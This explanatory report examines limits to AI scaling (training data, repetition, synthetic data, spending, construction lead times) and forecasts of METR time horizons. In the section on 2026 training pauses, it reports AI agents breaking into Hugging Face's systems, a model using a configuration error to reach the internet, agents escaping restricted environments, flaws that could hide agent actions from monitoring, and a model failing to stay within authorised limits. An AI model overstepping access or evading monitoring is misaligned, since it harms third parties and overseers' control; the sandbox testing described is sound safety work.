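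The size of the training run that available data can support depends heavily on a judgement about text quality. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtered web dataset that keeps 2.4% of a raw collection of 280 trillion tokens, whereas Epoch AI's illustration keeps 20%. The stricter rate would leave about an eighth of the data and support a run about a seventieth of the size. This comparison overstates the difference, because Epoch AI had already removed duplicates from its main estimate of web text.

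How much training data images and video would add is just as uncertain. One model uses 1,024 tokens for an image, while Epoch AI assumes that efficient encoding will need only the equivalent of 22. It estimates that there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which come to a little over 400 trillion tokens at 22 per image or second. Epoch AI concludes that visual data could support training runs ten times as large as text alone could, but by these figures, adding it to the 500 trillion tokens of text would not quite double the total, which would allow only three to four times as much compute. Researchers also know little about how much training on pictures improves a model's use of language.

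Data looks like a looser limit than power only if developers can repeat text or replace some of it with something else. Training once on the whole indexed web would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 1.7 × 10²⁹ if the web grows 50% by 2030, as expected. Both are below the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that power would allow.

### Training on the same data several times

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how repeated text compares with new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. For up to four passes, or *epochs*, repeated text was almost as useful as new text. The gains from further repetition faded quickly after about 16 epochs.

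The team summarised this in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues found an R* of about 15. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to different training runs and found an R* of 4.4 for ordinary models.

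| Passes over the data | Effective data if R* = 15 | Effective data if R* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 3.2 × U |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 4.5 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 5.3 × U |
| No limit | 16 × U | 5.4 × U |

The two fits give nearly the same estimate for four passes through the data, but their estimates of the maximum benefit from repetition differ threefold, which means an almost ninefold difference in compute.

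Repetition can also do harm, which neither version allows for. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

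Chai and Xiong also found that larger models tolerate less repetition when the dataset stays the same. The best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Frontier models are far larger, so the ten passes in Epoch AI's high-end illustration look optimistic. But the best number of passes hardly changed when unique data grew along with the model. Developers can therefore keep repeating text a few times if they also keep finding new text, but with a fixed collection, repetition helps less and less as their models grow.

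Better training methods can reduce the amount of data a model needs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition with averaging over several models and with regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. The combination needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline. This result is for 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the web's text, though the paper's fitted curves predict that the saving persists at larger scales.

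Repeating good text can also be better than adding poor text, within limits. Jha and colleagues found that unfiltered web text seen once beat strictly filtered text seen 32 times. They expect moderate filtering with moderate repetition to work best. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that mixing in computer code could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language.

The 300 trillion tokens in the 2024 forecast already include the gain from several passes, but not the savings from better training methods.

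### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small expert networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The compute needed for training depends on the *active* parameters, the ones each token uses. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that for a fixed amount of compute, the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones as they became sparser (with a smaller share of experts active). Each token then takes less compute, so the same total covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in another set of runs.

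The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues from Abnar and colleagues' results that text will run out much sooner than the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies. It estimates from their charts that a model with one in eight experts active needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and that a model with one in 32 active needs six times as many. The essay also starts from 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because Meta measured that ratio for Llama 3.

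| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, usual ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| One in 8 experts active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One in 32 experts active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The essay predicted that developers would have enough chips for the smaller run in 2026 and for the larger one in 2028 or 2029. By its estimate, repeating data could nearly supply enough tokens for the smaller run, but 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens probably would not work well for the larger one.

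These ratios describe the best design when data is plentiful. A developer who runs short of data can make the model denser, at some loss of efficiency. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) recommends this for reasoning. The ratios also come from runs of at most 10²¹ FLOP, so applying them to a run four million times as large is a guess.

More worryingly, mixture-of-experts models lose more performance when training data is repeated. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, their performance began to decline at four passes over the data, compared with eight for dense models, and after 32 passes the dense models had overtaken them. Strong *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, largely fixed the problem. With enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models outperformed the dense models even after more than 64 passes,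 although no method fully matched fresh data. The largest of these models had 8.5 billion parameters in total.

Sparsity can sometimes help. Wu and colleagues kept a share of a model's individual connections at zero and varied which ones were zero during training. With half the connections at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so repeated text stayed useful for longer.

### Synthetic data

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying ten million people to type new text for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and produce 70 trillion words. By comparison, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 37 trillion a year.

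Machine-written text may not be good for training. A model that learns from another model's output can lose the rarer features of human writing, and over several generations the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies that found it, and others in which mixing synthetic with human text reduced it. Machine-written text can also contain factual errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) lists examples, such as placing the German glue maker UHU in the Netherlands.

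Developers can filter out many errors if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program can test code and often check a mathematical result, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Essays are much harder to verify automatically. An imperfect checker also lets some errors through, however many attempts the developer generates.

Epoch AI estimated that generating a full set of good synthetic data would take about as much compute as training the new model on it, doubling the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, this would cause a delay of about six months. If the estimate is right, developers can overcome the data limit by using more chips and power, which are also limited. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its range for 2030.

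Developers have since used synthetic data on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for this work, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Rephrasing helps a model learn from what people have already written, but it adds few new facts, so it is more like repeating existing data than finding a new source of data.

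*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains small models entirely on synthetic data. They matched or trailed models trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. This is good evidence that models can learn more per token from well-designed text, but weaker evidence that developers can do without human text, because the models that generate synthetic data have generally learned from human text.

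### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

In this kind of *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model produces its own examples, so the developer needs problems and reliable checkers instead of more text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, playing only against itself.

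*Slowdown After 2028* argues that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out what a language model has already learned from text. It describes experiments that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test.

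Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises the chance to 90% on half the problems but lowers it to zero on the other half. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 2% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the original model solves 87% of the problems, while the trained model solves only 50% because it can no longer solve the other half.

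The essay also supports this view by citing a study in which 1,000 worked examples made ordinary models perform comparably to models trained with reinforcement learning. A dataset that small could hardly have taught the ordinary models much that was new.

Even if the sceptics are right, the gain is valuable. Outside a test, users often can't tell which of 400 answers is correct, so a model that is right the first time can do work that the original model could not. The experiments also covered only 150 to 450 training steps. The 2025 essay acknowledges that much more training might create new abilities, as it did in AlphaZero, and predicts that the question will be mostly settled by 2028.

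### Whether a lack of data has held developers back

Publicly disclosed datasets did not stop growing when the 2022 forecast said good text would run out. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, already more than the 9 trillion words of high-quality text that the forecast estimated were available. In 2025, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. The forecast was roughly right about how fast datasets would grow but greatly underestimated the stock of high-quality text.

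The 2024 forecast has held up better so far, though it can't be fully tested yet. If datasets doubled every year from 40 trillion tokens in early 2025, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2028, close to the median date. Some newer models have used less data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and Trinity Large used 17 trillion. Both come from smaller developers, so they are a poor guide to the largest training runs.

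Scarcity has nevertheless changed how developers train. Jha and colleagues describe repeating data as standard practice and call unique text a constraint as well as compute. Developers reuse text, and pay to rewrite it, because good new text is hard to find. This makes each improvement more expensive, but the disclosed figures do not show that it has stopped anyone from training a larger model. The largest developers are the hardest to judge. Villalobos and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from their analysis because OpenAI and Google had not published the size of the datasets.

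## Spending, construction time and decisions to pause

Supplies of power, chips and data may allow much larger training runs, but somebody has to pay for them and then wait for builders to finish the data centres. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training for safety reasons, while both were rapidly buying more compute.

### When more compute stops paying

A small model shows how cost can stop growth that supply would allow. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the published forecasts. Suppose a developer's annual revenue is a × C^b, where C is the amount of compute it pays for, and each unit of compute costs p:

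profit = a × C^b − p × C

If b is below 1, doubling the compute doubles the cost but less than doubles the revenue. Profit is highest when one more unit adds exactly as much revenue as it costs, which happens at

C = (a × b ÷ p)^(1/(1 − b))

The table assumes that the first unit brings in $10 billion and that b is 0.5.

| Compute | Revenue | Profit at $1 billion per unit | Profit at $0.5 billion per unit |
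|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units | $30 billion | $21 billion | $25.5 billion |
| 25 units | $50 billion | $25 billion (best) | $37.5 billion |
| 49 units | $70 billion | $21 billion | $45.5 billion |
| 100 units | $100 billion | 0 | $50 billion (best) |
| 225 units | $150 billion | −$75 billion | $37.5 billion |

At $1 billion per unit, the developer does best to stop at 25 units, although it could buy more. Halving the price raises the best amount to 100 units. In general, halving the price multiplies the best amount of compute by 2^(1/(1 − b)), which is 4 if b is 0.5, 32 if b is 0.8 and 1,024 if b is 0.9. Total spending is multiplied by half that factor, so it doubles if b is 0.5 and grows 16-fold if b is 0.8.

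If b is 1, every unit brings in the same revenue, so if the first one makes a profit, all later ones do too. If b is above 1, later units earn more than earlier ones. The developer then has no commercial reason to stop, and its spending is limited by how much money investors and lenders will provide. Competition can also push spending past the most profitable level. A developer fighting for customers may accept no profit at all, and at the higher price in the table it would then go to 100 units instead of 25.

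Any forecast of spending therefore depends heavily on b, for which nobody has a good estimate. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that if the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, the exponent would be almost exactly 1, which he finds hard to believe for something as messy as revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

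The charts may also understate the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, but that its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If revenue tripled while compute quadrupled, b would be 0.79. That figure is still too high if demand would have grown without the extra compute.

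Demand can also grow for other reasons. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a similar estimate) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that over the same period the company was short of computing power, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Its revenue rose mostly because customers wanted more of what it already sold, which in the model means a larger a. If a rises fivefold and b is 0.5, the best amount of compute rises 25-fold, so the practical ceiling can move a long way in a few months.

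### How construction time slows growth

Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. As Axios explains, a developer loses money if it buys too much and loses customers to its competitors if it buys too little. The *lead time*, the time between deciding to build something and using it, makes this harder. If demand could grow either twofold or fourfold a year, next year's demand is uncertain by a factor of two, but demand in three years is uncertain by a factor of eight.

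Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of compute, because each step up in investment requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
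| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

That works out at roughly one extra year for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors could in theory skip the intermediate stages and pay for a thousandfold increase at once. But the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost about $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, checking the returns from each before deciding on the next. They can't see those returns until the data centre is running, so longer construction delays every later decision.

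Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to about 2035. The earlier date assumes that OpenAI's compute, worth more than $15 billion at the time of the estimate, keeps growing about 2.2-fold a year.

Five years is plausible because the waits accumulate, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. Suppose a developer multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round of investment, starting in mid-2025. The first round takes a year, and each tenfold increase in compute makes a round one year longer. These assumptions are a reconstruction, but they lead to nearly the same date.

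| Compute after the round | Date if every round takes a year | Length of the round if lead times grow | Date if lead times grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | 1.0 years | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | 1.3 years | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | 1.7 years | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | 2.0 years | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | 2.4 years | late 2033 |
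| $1,701 billion | mid-2031 | 2.7 years | mid-2036 |

With growing lead times, the developer passes $1 trillion in late 2034, about four years later than it would with one-year rounds.

The result is sensitive to the assumed increase in lead time, and Epoch AI's figures for it are inconsistent. Its main argument uses a year for each tenfold increase, but its caveats give eight months as the central figure and four months as plausible. In the reconstruction, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in mid-2033, and four months would put it in early 2032.

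Epoch AI has other reservations about the argument. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Investors might also learn to use test results to predict returns, without waiting for a finished product. The argument is about a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of that compute.

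So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in total spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The slowdown may be appearing in the size of single sites. In a collection of posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI forecasts that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects a return to the trend after that. Developers can get around such a lull by building at several sites at once, but this would do little about the longest lead time in the table, because they all buy from the same few chip factories.

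### A model in which the best investment is $25 trillion

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, gives a very different estimate of how much investment makes sense. In the model, a benevolent planner decides how much the world saves and invests to maximise the present value of people's consumption. More compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more compute. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output.

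Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. Spending $25 trillion might therefore pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by even one year.

The planner counts benefits to everyone, whereas a company counts only its own revenue. In the default version, the planner also knows how much compute automation will take, which a real investor doesn't. Potlogea and Ho relaxed both assumptions. Letting developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks made a larger difference, and together the two changes reduced investment to about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion. *GATE* makes rapid expansion more expensive, but it doesn't explicitly include construction stages that must happen in sequence.

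Potlogea and Ho don't know why their result is so far from actual investment. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see something that the model gets wrong. They still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. This evidence is weak, because the same simulation predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. *GATE* is more useful for showing how much depends on full automation. If investors were sure that enough compute would achieve it, most of the usual reasons for stopping would disappear.

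### Two forecasts of a slowdown after 2027

According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest AI training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth came from larger budgets. If costs kept growing at the recent rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible, but thinks $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

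Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement would remain, so another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Readers objected that chips could get cheaper faster than this. Nvidia's very high profit margins would probably shrink if demand weakened. Nesov replied that removing those margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60% and save fewer than three of the 22 years. Another reader expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year and shorten the wait to about 17 years.

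A more general problem with the 1.4-fold rate is that it assumes a fixed budget. In the profit model above, cheaper compute also makes it worthwhile to spend more. If the price falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the most profitable amount of compute grows about twofold a year if b is 0.5 and 5.4-fold if b is 0.8. Nesov's rate is right if investors have no more money to give, but too low if they stopped because the next unit of compute wasn't worth its price.

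Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 for a different reason. Diminishing returns eventually make each method of scaling too expensive. He believes this is already happening to *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that, but it helps mainly with tasks that have checkable answers. Developers can also let a model do more computation for each question, but they pay for the extra computation every time someone uses the model.

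Ord expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. He accepts that a new method could take over when the existing ones run out, as different technologies did in the history of Moore's law.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, when pretraining was slowing down and reinforcement learning had yet to take over. The warning is fair, but it only shows that a new method arrived in time once. The essay's other argument is better because it doesn't rely on a discovery or on growing budgets. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment stayed at a constant share of the economy.

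But algorithms may not keep improving that fast without more compute. One of Nesov's readers guessed that if compute and hiring both stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years. Effective compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 2.6 years. That slowdown would be much milder than Nesov's figures for physical compute suggest.

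Ord also expected a small slowdown in 2026, but there is some evidence against that. Globaia summarises a review by the independent evaluator METR, carried out inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping researchers. But the estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, the kind Ord expected to keep improving.

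### Capital spending, revenue and debt in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that do most of the building. After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

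Revenue figures are less certain. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. If both OpenAI figures are right, the company's planned $50 billion of compute for the year fell from twice its annualised revenue to about 70% of it in seven months.

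Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 now looks more affordable than when he called it borderline, since it would cost about a seventh of one year's AI capital spending at the 2026 rate. A $770 billion system would cost more than three-quarters of that year's spending. The sharp rise in revenue is also the kind of commercial success Nesov said would keep budgets growing, although the two companies' combined $135 billion is still small compared with what the industry spends.

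Observers disagree about whether lenders will cover the difference. The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would take around $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing power, so it reflects the experience of smaller firms that have to raise money.

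Epoch AI reaches the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's borrowing. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. By August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. The largest deal works in four steps:

1. A company set up for this purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors as the equipment arrives.
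2. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

The largest protected part of the debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant defaults. Anthropic therefore didn't need $50 billion of its own or a long record of profits.

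This is good evidence that a shortage of money wasn't what limited Anthropic in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because about 87% of the largest loan depends on Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom and its partners describe that loan as the first in a programme of more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips would cost roughly $690 billion, and Broadcom or someone else would have to guarantee about $600 billion to cover the same share. Lenders might demand less protection after a few years of reliable payments, as Epoch AI expects, but they might demand more if one large customer defaulted.

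Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing at the present rate. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. From then on they can't grow much faster than the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029, or around 4% of world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, since constant spending still adds chips every year.

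Ord's and Nesov's main predictions are for 2027 or later, so these figures cannot confirm or refute them. The figures do show that spending had not levelled off in 2026.

### The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer can also decide not to train a model it could afford. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. *OpenAI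 Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

The pause was more limited than the headlines suggested. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research", and in another September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

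Both pauses delayed growth without lowering any upper limit. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5% below where it would have been, and an 11-day delay leaves it about 4% below.

Restrictions that remain after a pause could matter more than the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. If safeguards permanently made useful compute 10% more expensive, the most profitable amount of compute in the profit model would fall by 17% for b = 0.5 and by 38% for b = 0.8. But safeguards that prevent a serious accident could protect revenue, which would raise that amount.

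OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

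Anthropic's pause was narrower. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, so the pause does not seem to have delayed its products for long.

### The shelved model and calls to slow down

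OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed in September 2026. This decision affected the use of a model that OpenAI had already built. On 1 October OpenAI resumed training and internal use, but that did not settle the question of public release. The decision may prove to be only a delay. But if OpenAI repeatedly has to hold back models it has paid to train, each new one will earn less on average, and larger runs will be harder to justify.

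Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. CBS News quoted President Donald Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

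Outside evaluators could make future pauses more likely or longer, but they don't limit how much compute a company may use. Coordination on pace could limit it, if enough companies took part. The 1963 test ban treaty bound both superpowers, whereas a company that pauses alone has to expect its competitors to continue. Anthropic had this in mind when it changed its own policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

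## Forecasting the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts of power, chips and spending can be used to estimate training compute. Many forecasters then turn that estimate into a forecast of capability using the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured in human working time. Unlike a test score, the time horizon has no built-in maximum, because tasks can be any length.

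### How METR computes a time horizon

The evaluator METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first timed people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of these people are professionals with about five years' experience. They work as fast as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

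As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In terms of time, the curve is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^s)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, s is the steepness of the curve and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, P is one half.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a steepness of about 0.8. The same curve then predicts 26% success on eight-hour tasks, and 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

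The horizon measures task difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Values and doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives at least 16 hours for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. The last value in the table is less certain because it comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a news report on METR's update of November 2026.

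| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit starts. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 196 days (3.6-fold growth a year) for the full series since 2019, 131 days (7-fold) for models since 2023 and 89 days (17-fold) for models since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, for the November update.

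In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting method that discourages extreme curves. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. With horizons doubling every four months, that equals less than six weeks of progress. The change of tasks in January had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214.

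### Three curves through the same points

METR extends the trend as a steady exponential. It found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used a curve that speeds up. One argument for this is that better AI systems help build their successors. Another is that long tasks have many skills in common. A system that can plan, keep records and correct itself for a month may need few new skills to work for two months, whereas going from one minute to two hours requires skills that one-minute tasks don't test.

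If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The total is 80 months if each takes 5% less time and about 27 months if each takes 15% less, so the date when task length would become infinite is very sensitive to a percentage that nobody can measure well.

The curve could level off if its inputs grow more slowly. Growth in compute may slow once budgets and power supplies stop expanding so quickly. Some of the speed-up since 2024 may also be temporary if, as Toby Ord argues, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute only for a while.

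The table starts all three curves at 40 hours. The exponential curve doubles every four months. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The third curve levels off at an invented ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Time from start | Exponential | Accelerating | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 1 year | 320 | 420 | 250 |
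| 2 years | 2,560 | 16,600 | 730 |
| 3 years | 20,500 | 150 million | 960 |

After a year, the highest forecast is only 1.7 times the lowest, a difference well within the uncertainty of recent measurements. After two years, the forecasts range from about four months to about eight years of full-time work.

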